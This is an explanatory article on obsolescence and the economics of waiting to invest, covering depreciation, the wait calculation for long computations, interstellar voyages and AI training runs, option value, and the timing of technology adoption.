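# Obsolescence and the Returns to Waiting under Rapid Technological Change

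## What obsolescence is and what is in dispute

Obsolescence is the loss of an asset's value because better or cheaper alternatives appear, even though the asset works as well as before. It concerns anyone who buys durable equipment while technology improves, since the same money would buy something better next year. Economists and people who plan very long space missions have studied whether such a buyer should buy now or wait, and they disagree.

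Bernhard Kellermann's novel *The Tunnel*, a German bestseller of 1913, contains an early version of the problem. An engineer named Mac Allan persuades American financiers to pay for a railway under the Atlantic. His crews dig for twenty-four years before the last two headings meet, and the first train runs in the twenty-sixth. According to *A Radium Age Take on the ‘Wait Equation’* (2022), an essay on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, nobody wants to take the train by the end of the story, because aircraft already cross from New York to Berlin in less than a day.

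Kellermann's own ending is less tidy than that usual summary, because Allan's machinery is obsolete but his tunnel is not, at least not yet. In a newspaper article, Allan concedes that time has overtaken him. His drills are old-fashioned, other crews have bored through the Rocky Mountains faster than he could have, and he will have to replace all his machines. But his train makes the crossing in about 24 hours, while German airships take 36 and the fastest boats take two and a half days. Only the rich can afford the boats and airships, and passengers have booked every seat on the train for the first three months.

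### Wear, obsolescence and progress

Physical depreciation is the value an asset loses by wearing out or breaking, which economists write as a rate, *d* per year. A lorry tyre loses value this way with every mile. Obsolescence lowers the value of assets that still work perfectly. In the novel, the steamship companies foresee this on the day the newspapers announce the tunnel, because they could melt down 400,000 tons of seaworthy ships once the trains run.

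The OECD's statistical manual *Measuring Capital* (2009) takes its definition of obsolescence from the economists Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff, who allowed for two causes. A superior alternative may come on the market, or conditions may change so that the old equipment no longer suits them, as when the oil shock of 1973 hurt the owners of oil-burning machines. Only the first cause gives a buyer a reason to wait. The manual's example of a superior alternative is the electronic calculator, which abruptly cut the value of existing electromechanical calculators in the 1960s. National accountants leave losses like this out of depreciation because they were unforeseen, as they do with losses from war or natural disaster.

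Economic depreciation is the yearly rate at which an asset's value falls with age, from wear and obsolescence together. Say a new machine costs $100 and wear reduces its capacity by 5% in a year. Over the same year, the price of a new machine with the original performance falls to $80. The year-old machine should then sell for 95% of $80, or $76, so its economic depreciation is 24%.

Official statistics divide the loss differently. The OECD manual compares a new asset with a year-old one at the same date's prices, so in this example it would count the $4 between $80 and $76 as depreciation and the other $20 as a holding loss. This suits the purpose of measuring how much investment would keep an economy's productive capacity intact. The manual accepts that the price fall should also be counted if the aim is to preserve the purchasing power of the owners' wealth. Somebody choosing between a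 machine and cash has that aim.

For computers the difference can be large. The manual cites Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2007), who found that resold personal computers lose a negligible amount of value through age itself, after accounting for obsolescence. Their result covers only machines that were resold, so it leaves out those that broke. Short service lives, which the statisticians do count, also narrow the gap between the two measures. Even so, anyone who copies a depreciation rate from the national accounts may miss a substantial part of what a computer's owner loses.

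The frontier is the best technology that anyone can buy or build at a given date. In office arithmetic, it moved from electromechanical to electronic calculators within a few years. A vintage is all the capital that firms built at one date with that date's technology, such as the electromechanical calculators of 1959. Old vintages do not disappear when the frontier moves. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, note that the best plant in an industry can be two or three times as productive as the average one, or more, so an owner can evidently be far behind the frontier and stay in business.

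Much depends on whether that owner can catch up without buying again. Embodied progress is improvement that an owner can get only by buying new equipment. In his conference talk *After “Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function”*, the growth theorist Robert Solow (2001) gave the example of the jet engine, which could not affect productivity, however clever its design, unless airlines bought jets. Disembodied progress raises the output of existing equipment as well as new, as when a time-and-motion study leads a factory to reorganise the work around its current machines. Retrofitting lies somewhere between the two, and Solow had heard that chemical engineers design much of their new technology so that old plants can adopt it.

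This distinction is close to decisive for the timing of a purchase. An early investor puts its income into the capital available now, while a later entrant starts or buys later with newer technology. If all progress were disembodied, the early investor would receive every improvement too, and the later entrant would gain nothing by waiting. When progress is embodied, the improvement goes to those who can still buy new capital.

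Economists have found it hard to measure how much progress is embodied in new equipment. Solow modeled embodied progress in 1958, but the idea languished for decades because it "seemed to cut no empirical ice at all". One reason is that the average age of equipment hardly changes in a steadily growing economy, so the effect is hard to see in the data. Economists later used prices to measure it. In the model that Greenwood and Jovanovic use, giving up one unit of consumption buys *q* units of new capital, so the price of a unit of capital is *p* = 1/*q*, and a falling *p* measures embodied progress. In the postwar United States, that price fell by about 4% a year relative to consumer goods.

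This measure does not distinguish between machines getting cheaper and machines getting better. Solow points out that aggregate figures and price indexes cannot separate the two, and the difference need not matter to a buyer with $100 to spend. Inferring technology from prices assumes competitive markets, however, and Solow urged his colleagues to try other theories of pricing and see how much their results changed.

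A fall of 4% a year is slow. At that rate, equipment loses about a third of its value to obsolescence in ten years, compared with nearly nine tenths at the 20% rate in the example above.

### Three uses of income

An agent with income can consume it, buy today's capital with it, or hold it and buy capital later. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), split this choice into two decisions. A person first decides how much income to save rather than consume, and then in what form to hold those savings. In the dispute about obsolescence, waiting is a choice about the second decision. It means holding savings in a liquid form, such as bank deposits or short-term government bonds, to buy better capital later.

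The word "waiting" can be confusing. Late nineteenth-century economists used it for any postponement of consumption, so it covered all saving, including saving invested in machines. In ordinary speech it suggests idleness, so people who hear that a firm is waiting easily conclude that it has failed to reinvest.

Suppose three firms each earn $100. The first pays it all to its owners, who spend it on holidays. The second buys a machine. The third buys government bonds and plans to buy a machine in two years. Only the first firm has stopped accumulating. The third has saved the same share of its income as the second, and its money earns interest until it buys the machine.

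Confusing these cases leads to two bad arguments. The first is that early investment must win because it compounds. Money in bonds also compounds, so the issue is which grows faster. The second is that an early investor ends up richer than someone who consumed instead because of when the investor bought, but the whole difference may come from having saved at all.

Advice to wait may be sound for one small buyer but useless to an industry, because there is a limit to how many agents can wait at once. A single firm can sell its machines and hold bonds, but somebody has to own the machines that exist. If every owner tried to sell, the price of machines would fall until holding them became attractive again. Progress may also depend on purchases. Greenwood and Jovanovic describe a model by Kenneth Arrow in which the makers of capital goods become more efficient by making them. If all buyers held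 back under those conditions, the improvement they were waiting for would not arrive.

### The question and four answers

The $100 machine gives a simple example of when buying capital today leaves an investor worse off than waiting to buy better capital. Suppose the interest rate is 4% and the machine's earnings arrive at the end of the year. An agent who waited then has $104, which buys 1.30 machines at the new price of $80. The early investor has a worn machine with 95% of its original capacity, plus its rental, which is what a unit of capital earns in a year before depreciation.

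If the rental was $40, the early investor can buy half a new machine with it and ends up ahead, with 1.45 machines' worth of capacity against 1.30. A rental of only $20 buys a quarter of a machine, which leaves the early investor behind with 1.20. The early investor breaks even at a rental of $28, which covers $4 of interest and the $24 fall in the machine's value. Economists call this amount the user cost. In later years the machine's rental tends to fall too, because competitors with cheaper equipment can sell the product for less, even though the old machine still does nearly the same work.

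Four answers have been proposed, and the simplest is to wait. If tools improve fast enough, someone who starts later with better tools finishes sooner. Writers on interstellar travel use a "wait calculation" to find the best departure date.

Uncertainty is another reason to wait. A firm that bought electromechanical calculators shortly before electronic ones appeared could not get its money back, while a firm that had kept its cash could buy either kind. When a purchase is hard to reverse, keeping the choice open has some value, even if the purchase looks profitable on average.

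Others reply that timing hardly matters, because prices adjust. The OECD manual quotes the economist Dale Jorgenson, who argued in 1999 that buyers anticipate improvements in quality and that asset prices already reflect those expectations. He was arguing that statisticians need no separate accounting entry for obsolescence, but the same reasoning applies to when to buy. If everybody expects the $100 machine to be worth $76 in a year, nobody will pay $100 for it unless they expect it to earn at least $28. Buyers wait until the price falls or the rental rises enough that buying now and buying later should return about the same. The argument is strong for obsolescence that people foresee. Price adjustment cannot protect the owner of an electromechanical calculator from a surprise, though the market price might still have reflected the risk correctly.

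The last answer is to invest early. Capital bought early starts earning sooner, its owner can put the earnings into newer vintages, and using a technology teaches things that a newcomer has yet to learn. This learning is expensive. Greenwood and Jovanovic suggest that the schooling, training and other costs of putting new technologies to use may come to 10% of American output, against about 3% for research and development. A firm that has already paid these costs has a head start, provided the knowledge still applies to the next vintage. It may not, because workers trained for one technology can become obsolete along with it, as Greenwood and Jovanovic also observe.

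The four camps disagree largely over quantities: how fast capital loses value, how much it earns before it does, and what its owner carries forward to the next generation of equipment. In Allan's project, the drills lost their value quickly, but a tunnel through rock goes out of date more slowly. For twenty-five years, interest was due on a tunnel that took no passengers across the ocean. He kept a good deal at the end, including the harbours and cities he had built on the rubble and the prospect of adding parallel tunnels, which he expected to be comparatively easy and cheap.

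The same quantities matter for firms that AI systems may come to run. If such firms compete by reinvesting, how much of the economy each ends up owning depends on its reinvestment share, the fraction of gross income that it puts back into assets, and also on which assets it buys and when. During an AI takeoff, a period in which AI makes technology and output grow much faster than before, machines bought in January could be far behind the frontier by December. Selection would then favour firms that time their purchases well, which may or may not include those that put every dollar into hardware as soon as they receive it.

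## The case for waiting: the wait calculation

The simplest argument for waiting is about one long job, such as a voyage or a large computation, that somebody wants to finish as early as possible. If they know how long the job would take with today's tools and how fast those tools are improving, they can calculate the best time to start.

### Deriving the best wait

Suppose a job would take *N* years with today's technology, and the speed of the newest technology grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. After a wait of *s* years, the job itself takes only *N* exp(−*gs*) years. Somebody who waits that long therefore finishes at

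*T* = *s* + *N* exp(−*gs*)

years from now. A longer wait adds to *s* but shortens the job. The derivative of *T* with respect to *s* is 1 − *gN* exp(−*gs*), which equals zero when

*s* = (1/*g*) ln(*gN*).

This wait gives the earliest finish. The job then takes exactly 1/*g* years, however long it would have taken at the outset, and the total time, including the wait, is (1/*g*)(1 + ln(*gN*)). If *N* is less than 1/*g*, the logarithm is negative and the best plan is to start today.

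If growth is 7% a year, the threshold 1/*g* is about 14 years. Waiting one year shortens a 40-year job by 2.7 years, so the job finishes 1.7 years sooner. The same wait shortens a 10-year job by only about eight months, so that job finishes about four months later. 1/*g* is 1.44 times the doubling time.

### Long computations

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked this out for scientists who buy a computer to run one big calculation, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They were half joking and called the wait "slacking", but the mathematics is sound. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, which puts 1/*g* at 26 months. Any computation that would take less than 26 months on a current machine finishes earliest if it starts at once.

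If a computation would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today, the best time to start is a year from now. The scientists can then buy a faster computer that finishes the work in 26 months. The total is 38 months, about 3.25 months less than if they had started right away.

That is a saving of only 8%, and near the threshold the timing hardly matters. The same scientists could delay the purchase by up to 26 months and still finish no later than if they had begun immediately. The gain is large only for much longer jobs. With the best wait, a job that would take four times the threshold, or nearly nine years, finishes in about 60% of that time, including the wait.

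At least one project has applied the rule to its own work. *Computational Asteroseismology* (2001) describes a home-made computer cluster for studying the vibrations of stars, and reports that its calculations fell below the rule's 26-month threshold, so waiting a year before building the cluster would have been a mistake.

The chemist Daan Frenkel later derived the same threshold, 2.17 years, for a race between two research groups. One group starts a massive simulation at once, hoping to solve a problem first, while the other waits for a faster machine. In *Simulations*, Frenkel (2012) concluded that it is not useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. He also warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

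People can easily overrate waiting if they compare speeds instead of finishing dates. One reader of Centauri Dreams recalled running a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982. When he wrote, his three-year-old $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours, and he said this encouraged him to wait. But a one-year job is well below the threshold above which waiting helps. With computers doubling in speed every 18 months, waiting a year in 1982 would have meant finishing after nearly 20 months instead of 12.

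### Starships

The calculation gives much more dramatic answers for voyages to the stars because they take so long. Andrew Kennedy named it the wait calculation and used it to analyse what he called an incentive trap, in which a civilisation may keep putting off its first interstellar voyage because the travellers expect faster ships to overtake them.

*Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy 2006) uses the example of a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. At 150 kilometres per second, the trip would take 12,000 years. If the speed of travel doubles every century, 1/*g* is 144 years, so the best plan is to wait 638 years and then travel for 144. The travellers would arrive 782 years from now, more than eleven thousand years before a ship that left today. Kennedy also gave a rounder version, which Centauri Dreams quotes, with a 690-year wait and a 100-year trip that ends only eight years later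 than the best plan.

Second-hand accounts of Kennedy's result give different numbers. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* quotes him as recommending departure in about 635 years, for a trip of 145 years, if growth continues at 1.4% a year. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, treats the 1.4% as growth in speed and gives a total of 712 years.

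Heller's reading cannot be right if the quotation is accurate, because a speed that grew by 1.4% a year would double every 50 years and the best trip would last 72 years. Most likely, 1.4% is the growth rate of the energy powering the ship, or of the economy supporting it. Speed rises with the square root of kinetic energy, so 1.4% growth in energy means about 0.7% growth in speed, which doubles it every century. That gives Kennedy's 635 and 145 years almost exactly. Neither reading gives 712 if the calculation starts from a 12,000-year trip.

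Heller, an astronomer at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, estimated the growth rate from historical speeds, starting with a steam locomotive in 1804 at about one metre per second and ending with the Voyager 1 space probe in 2015 at about 17,000. Speed grew by 4.72% a year between the two, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, once a ship can reach its target within about 22 years, waiting for a faster one gains nothing.

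With Heller's growth rate instead of Kennedy's, the 12,000-year trip to Barnard's Star would take less than 160 years, including the wait, rather than 782. So the answer depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody can know centuries ahead. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and his trend line connects different kinds of vehicle, with jumps whenever a new technology arrived.

The speed of light also limits any such trend. A ship at more than half the speed of light cannot double its speed, so Heller assumed that ships' kinetic energy keeps growing instead. Close to the speed of light, extra energy adds little speed, so travellers gain less by waiting and should leave somewhat earlier.

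For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, this correction is tiny. The best time to leave is when ships can reach 19.6% of the speed of light, close to the 20% planned for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push gram-sized sails to the stars with lasers. The 22-year rule fails for more distant stars. A ship would have to travel faster than light to reach a star 25 light-years away in 22 years. For 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light-years away, Heller's best departure speed is 57% of the speed of light, for a trip of about 29 years.

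### AI training runs

The same threshold appears in the training of AI models, where a developer runs thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce one set of weights. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who must finish by a fixed date *T* and wants as much computation as possible for the money. A run that starts at time *S* performs computation proportional to exp(*gS*)(*T* − *S*), because later hardware is better but has less time to work. This amount is largest when the run's length, *T* − *S*, is 1/*g*. A developer whose run lasts longer than 1/*g* could get more computation by starting later, with better technology, and finishing on the same day.

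The difficulty is deciding what belongs in *g*. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware performance per dollar was growing at a continuous rate of 0.281 a year, which alone would limit training runs to 3.6 years. Better training algorithms added 0.541 and cut the limit to 1.2 years. Including developers' budgets, which were growing faster still, cut it to 6.5 months.

Those growth rates are now out of date. Epoch AI, the research group behind the analysis, has since recalculated the limit with hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. The longest worthwhile run is now 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months that mostly reflects uncertainty about algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates under which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. If only algorithms improved,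 these estimates would imply limits of about 9 to 12 months. At a sixfold improvement a year, the top of Epoch AI's range for algorithms, the limit (1/*g*) would be about 6.7 months.

Actual runs have mostly been shorter than any of these limits, so their developers had nothing to gain by waiting. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* (2023) tested the theory on 95 training runs, the longest of which took six months. But Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027, give or take a couple of years.

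The limit probably doesn't explain how developers behave. In the 95 runs, the average chip was already two and a half years old and gave its users about half the performance per dollar they could have had. Developers who timed their runs to get the best hardware would be unlikely to use chips that old. New chips also come out only every year or two, so waiting a few weeks usually doesn't bring a better one.

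Epoch AI concedes part of this in a reply now at the top of the same post, saying that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects an upper limit of roughly a year on training runs to hold while progress stays this fast. That seems reasonable, though runs shorter than the limit are weak evidence for the theory behind it.

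### What happens when the owner can upgrade

In all these examples, whoever starts must keep using the technology available at the start. A crew cannot change ships halfway to Barnard's Star. Frenkel called the same assumption "somewhat unrealistic" for computers, and it matters more than anything else in the calculation.

Now suppose the scientists with the 41.2-month computation can always use the newest machine that a given price would buy. If they start today, after *T* months they have done (exp(*gT*) − 1)/*g* months' worth of work at today's speed. They finish after (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gN*) months, or 24.7 months, which beats the best wait by more than a year. They have no reason to delay, because they get the faster machines either way and waiting would lose computing time.

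However, they spend more. Suppose the machine costs $100 and its resale value falls at the same rate as the price of new computing power. If we ignore interest and wear, the three plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Finished after | Spending, less the machine's final value |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now and keep the machine | 41.2 months | $80 |
| Wait 12 months, then buy | 38.0 months | $63 |
| Rent the newest $100 machine throughout | 24.7 months | $95 |

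A renter who spread only $63 evenly would get a smaller machine and need 42 months, longer than the buyer who waited. So lock-in explains why starting now looks bad for a buyer, but some of the renter's speed comes from the extra money.

A renter on a tight budget would do better to wait about two years and then rent a great many machines for a very short time. Sevilla and colleagues point out that AI developers who rent chips have this incentive. In practice, only a limited number of chips can usefully share one training run, so developers cannot leave the whole job until the last few hours.

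Developers who own their chips can upgrade partway through more easily than a starship's crew, but less easily than developers who rent. They can save a half-trained model and resume on a larger or newer set of chips. In a case added in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues assume developers can spend incoming money on new chips during the run. Developers then have less reason to delay the start until their budget has grown, and the limit on the run's length rises from 6.5 months to 10.2.

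That calculation still fixes the training algorithm at the start. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* objected that developers can also resume a run after improving the learning method. If they could apply every improvement immediately, Epoch AI's newer growth rates would limit a run to about 17 months, twice the 8.6 months for a run with a fixed method. Disembodied progress of this kind gives owners less reason to wait, because they can apply it to a run they have already started.

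### Income, later jobs and other people's progress

The wait calculation assumes that a job, like a voyage, has no value until it is complete, but many jobs produce something of value earlier. For the first 32 months of the 41.2-month example, the scientists who start at once have done more of the work than those who wait, but they fall behind after that. If partial results are useful, or if customers pay for them, starting early may be better even though it means finishing later.

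The calculation also leaves out interest on the money held while waiting. At 4% interest, the savings can buy a slightly larger computer each month, and if speed rises in proportion to spending, the 26-month threshold drops to about 24. This favours waiting, but the effect is small compared with what a productive machine earns. The $100 machine that earned $40 in its first year was worth buying even though the price of its replacement fell by a fifth.

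*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* notes that chips remain useful after a training run. Their owner can use them for the next model or rent them out, so charging their whole price to a single run makes an early purchase look worse than it is. The reader with the 1982 computation mentioned another benefit of starting early, which was that he would have learned nothing at the time if he had not written and tested his code.

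He also saw that waiting worked for him only because others were making the hardware, and that progress would stop if every buyer waited. Starships are a harder case because it is not obvious who would develop the engines while humanity waited.

Kennedy answered that growth is very resilient. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) recounts some of his historical evidence. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and the population did not recover until 1600. Yet within about 150 years of the plague, Europeans had better ships, double-entry bookkeeping and regular voyages to the Far East. The post, written by a medievalist by training, calls this optimism "hard to swallow". Even if Kennedy is right about economies as a whole, interstellar engines might not improve on schedule if nobody is building any.

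### A date to leave

In a Centauri Dreams discussion, the paper reminded one reader of the cliché about Columbus staying at home because someone would invent jet airliners in a few hundred years. Others feared that if every generation left the voyage to the next, nobody would ever go. Kennedy replied that most of them had missed the point. He said he had shown how to calculate which departure would arrive first, and was not defending what he called the "Columbus fallacy". In a race to colonise a planet, he argued, a group that left at the wrong time could come last.

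If growth continues as expected, the best departure date stays the same as it approaches. After a century of waiting, the 12,000-year trip has become a 6,000-year trip, and the best remaining wait has fallen from 638 years to 538. From the best date onward, ships arrive in the order they leave, so a crew that leaves on that date need not fear being overtaken by a faster ship.

Kennedy therefore considered it irrational to keep waiting out of fear that future technology would make the journey redundant. He also warned travellers against holding out for a sudden breakthrough, which he thought unlikely to change the overall rate of growth. In a later paper, *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy, 2013), he advised Project Icarus, a design study for an interstellar probe, to develop a crewed colonising mission "from now". This advice is consistent with a late departure, because ships will only become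 faster if people work on them.

He allowed that if growth rates change, leaving earlier may be better. If progress in his example stopped after 300 years, the trip would take 1,500 years however much later the crew left. A crew that kept to the original plan would wait another 338 years for a ship no faster than the one already available.

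## The case for waiting when progress is uncertain

Few buyers know the growth rate used to calculate how long to wait. A steelmaker or an airline may know only that something better will probably appear some day. Such a buyer can't work out the best date to buy, but can decide how good today's equipment has to be to be worth buying. The usual rule is to buy when expected earnings exceed the cost, but if the purchase is hard to undo, they should exceed it by a margin.

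### Expected improvements

In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued, in an essay reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that economists had neglected expectations of further improvement as a cause of slow adoption. A firm may have good reason to turn down a profitable new machine if it expects a better version soon, even though the decision looks irrational to anyone who assumes the machine will stay as it is.

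Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives an example of such a delay. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no big American producer adopted it until 1964. In 1968 only 12.2% of American steel capacity used the furnace. By 1980 the share was 80%, so the furnace was evidently profitable. The economist Ulrich Doraszelski suggested that steelmakers may have been waiting for the new process to mature.

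Slow adoption alone doesn't prove Rosenberg's view. Hoppe's survey covers several other explanations, including workers whose skills fit only the old technology and firms whose long experience has made the old process cheap to run. But there is some direct evidence for Rosenberg's view in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss 1994), which tested a model of firms that expect the best current technology to improve and found support for it.

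Balcer and Lippman published an influential model of the problem in 1984. In it, a firm knows the value of the best current technology but not when a better one will arrive. The firm should upgrade only when its own equipment lags the best available technology by more than a certain amount. News of a coming discovery can lead it to delay buying technology already on sale, so faster progress in research can slow adoption.

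The firm may also adopt a technology it once rejected. *Disruptive Innovation in a Declining Market* (Hagspiel, Huisman and colleagues, 2017) explains that this can happen in Balcer and Lippman's model because the chance of a discovery depends on the time since the last one. If a long time without a discovery suggests that research has stalled, the firm has less reason to wait and may buy the existing machine.

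### A purchase in two periods

Suppose a firm can buy a machine for $20. The machine will earn $5 in its first year and $25 over the rest of its life, a profit of $10 if we ignore interest. There is an even chance of a breakthrough within the year. If it comes, the firm can buy a new machine that yields a profit of $40. If it doesn't, the firm can still buy the old machine, a year late, for a profit of $5.

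Waiting is therefore worth $22.50 on average, compared with $10 for buying now. The firm should wait even though the old machine meets the usual test of earning more than it costs.

This comparison assumes that a firm buying now can never buy the new machine. If the firm can buy it later, much of the advantage of waiting disappears.

| Plan | Profit if a breakthrough comes | Profit if not | Average |
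|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then buy | $40 | $5 | $22.50 |
| Buy now and keep the machine | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Buy now, scrap it for the new machine | $25 | $10 | $17.50 |
| Buy now, resell it at half price for the new machine | $35 | $10 | $22.50 |
| Buy now, then run both machines | $50 | $10 | $30 |

An early buyer who scraps the old machine and buys the new one earns $5 from the old machine, loses the $20 it cost and makes $40 on the new one. Allowing for this replacement cuts the advantage of waiting from $12.50 to $5, and if the old machine can be resold for half its price, waiting has no advantage. A firm that can use both machines side by side does better by buying now, but it needs enough customers for both and enough money for a second purchase.

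When the new machine replaces the old one, waiting pays only if the chance of a breakthrough times the loss on the old machine exceeds the first year's income. Here, a one-half chance of losing $20 gives an expected loss of $10, which exceeds the $5 of income, so waiting pays. This comparison uses the user cost again, with an expected loss instead of a certain one. In *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, Davis and Cairns (2015) reach much the same rule for investments that an owner can undo completely, which is to invest once the cash flow covers the opportunity cost of the capital.

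### Option value and the investment threshold

The firm in this example waits because technology will improve on average. It would wait just as readily for a guaranteed profit of $22.50. Uncertainty gives the firm another reason to wait when it is free to buy nothing.

Suppose a project costs $100 and would bring in earnings worth $110 today. In a year those earnings will be worth either $150 or $70, with even odds, so the average is still $110. Investing now yields $10. A firm that waits makes $50 in the good case and stays out in the bad one, for an average of $25 before interest. It gains $15 by keeping its choice open, even though the project hasn't improved on average. Economists call this gain option value because the firm, like the holder of a financial option, has the right to buy but no obligation to.

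McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how high the bar should be when a project's value fluctuates continuously. Let *V* be the present value of its earnings and *F* its cost, which the firm can't recover. The firm should invest once

*V*/*F* = *ε*/(*ε* − 1),

where *ε* is the positive solution of

½*σ*²*ε*(*ε* − 1) + *αε* = *r*.

Here *r* is the interest rate, *α* is the expected yearly growth rate of *V*, and *σ*² is the variance of its yearly changes. If *r* and *σ*² are both 0.02 and *α* is zero, *ε* is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. A variance of 0.02 means typical yearly swings of about 14%, smaller than the stock market's.

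The investment threshold depends heavily on *α*, the expected growth rate of the project's value. If the value tends to rise by just 1% a year, the formula gives a threshold of 3.4 times the cost. If it tends to fall by 25% a year, the threshold is only 1.04 times the cost, according to a table in the working-paper version, McDonald and Siegel (1982).

Despite the second figure, a firm can still have reason to wait when obsolescence is rapid, because *α* describes an opportunity the firm has not yet taken rather than a machine it already owns. The opportunity shrinks when, for example, other firms are learning to copy a product. It grows when the same money buys better equipment every year, and the firm should then set a higher threshold for investing.

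McDonald and Siegel also consider a sudden end to the opportunity, perhaps because another innovator brings out something better first. The effect is the same as adding the yearly chance of such an event to the interest rate. A 10% chance would lower the bar from 2 to 1.33. The bar would also be lower if the opportunity expired on a known date, as a patent does. If the firm could always get its money back, waiting would have no value.

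### Successive technologies

In 1998 Farzin, Huisman and Kort studied a firm that faces a whole series of improvements, with both their dates and their sizes unknown. Hagspiel and colleagues use a simpler version in which every improvement is the same size, and their formula shows where the higher bar comes from. Suppose the firm can buy only once, at a cost of *I*, and has no existing product to protect. Improvements arrive at an average rate of *λ* a year, and each adds *u* to the yearly profit the firm could earn by buying. It should buy when that profit reaches

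*rI* + *λu*/*r*.

The first term is the interest on the purchase price. The second is the firm's expected gain from waiting another year, because an extra profit of *u* every year forever is worth *u*/*r* today.

A machine that costs $50 and earns $5 a year just covers its interest at a 10% rate. If there is also a 5% chance each year of an improvement that would add $5 to the yearly profit, the firm should wait for a machine that earns $7.50 a year. Rare large breakthroughs and frequent small ones raise this threshold equally if average progress is the same.

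A firm that can buy several times has less reason to wait, as the two-period example showed. Farzin, Huisman and Kort went further and concluded that a firm with a limited number of purchases should apply the usual test of whether earnings exceed costs. Doraszelski later found an error in their analysis. According to Hoppe, his corrected result is that the threshold for buying stays above the usual one for any finite number of purchases. A higher threshold makes sense because each purchase uses up one of the firm's remaining chances to upgrade.

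Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, add learning to the problem and distinguish four strategies. In the 1960s, for example, a "compulsive" firm would buy an electromechanical calculator and then an electronic one. A "leapfrog" firm would skip the first and buy the second. A "buy-and-hold" firm would buy the electromechanical model and keep it. A "laggard" would wait until electronic calculators appeared and then buy an electromechanical one, perhaps at a discount.

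Firms that adopt the current technology get better at using the next one. Two firms facing the same choice may therefore decide differently because of what they bought before, and a firm may sensibly buy a machine it expects to replace. A buy-and-hold firm pays for this learning but never applies it to a later technology, because it doesn't upgrade.

All these models treat breakthroughs as independent of the buyer's own market. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2021), in *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs*, drop that assumption. Aircraft makers, for instance, have more reason to develop a new plane when air traffic is booming. In the paper's model, developers race to supply a new technology, and one of them supplies it as soon as the market is good enough to repay the development cost. The buyer doesn't know that cost, so it can't tell how good the market has to get before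 the technology arrives.

Whenever the market reaches a new high, a breakthrough may be about to happen, so the buyer never chooses the existing technology at that moment. If the market then falls, no breakthrough can come until it passes the old peak. After a large enough fall, the buyer takes the existing technology.

A hypothetical airline would buy today's plane at a traffic index of 120 if no better plane were possible. Because a better one is possible, the airline waits while the index climbs to 200 and buys only when it falls back to 180. If the index had peaked at 400, the airline might have bought at 370. The airline buys at a higher level when the peak is higher, and if the market can grow without limit, so can the return the airline requires from the existing plane.

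Firms should therefore buy established technology in downturns and new technology in booms. Cheaper development also makes buyers wait longer, because a breakthrough seems closer. The result applies best to equipment that developers design for one industry. Décamps and colleagues accept that the older assumption may be fairly harmless for general-purpose technologies, whose progress depends less on any one group of customers.

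### Learning without committing

A firm that waits earns nothing from equipment it hasn't bought and learns little about how to use it, so it may be unprepared when it finally buys. Advocates of waiting usually reply that the firm can learn from small trials and keep most of its money for later.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, September 2026) models a firm choosing whether to deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. After one period, the firm sees how far the frontier has moved. If it ran a pilot or waited, it can then deploy if that looks profitable.

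A firm that deploys without waiting earns income sooner, but its system may fall behind. Tewari uses a parameter, *ρ*, for the share of later progress that an installed system captures without a second deployment. The firm is stuck with its original technology if *ρ* = 0, as a starship's crew would be, and gets every improvement if *ρ* = 1, as if all progress were disembodied. A firm can raise *ρ* by building a system that lets it swap one AI model for another.

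Immediate deployment is the best choice if *ρ* is at least

*ρ** = (*V* − *D*₀)/*B*.

*V* is now the value of piloting or waiting, whichever is higher. *D*₀ is the value of deploying if the system captures no later progress, and *B* is the extra value of capturing all the progress the firm expects. Tewari's examples set today's frontier at 1, the cost of full deployment at 2, and the cost of a pilot at 0.12.

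| Expected frontier | Share captured (*ρ*) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

With these values, *ρ** is about 66% when the expected frontier is 1.4, 48% when it is 1.8 and 73% when it is 2.4. Somewhat faster progress favours deploying now because the firm can gain more by upgrading its system, but much faster progress favours the pilot because the firm can apply what it learned to a far better technology.

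Tewari, who works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and business software, chose the numbers to illustrate the different cases, not to estimate real costs. He does cite some evidence that firms hold back. Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after the public launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty and the value of waiting.

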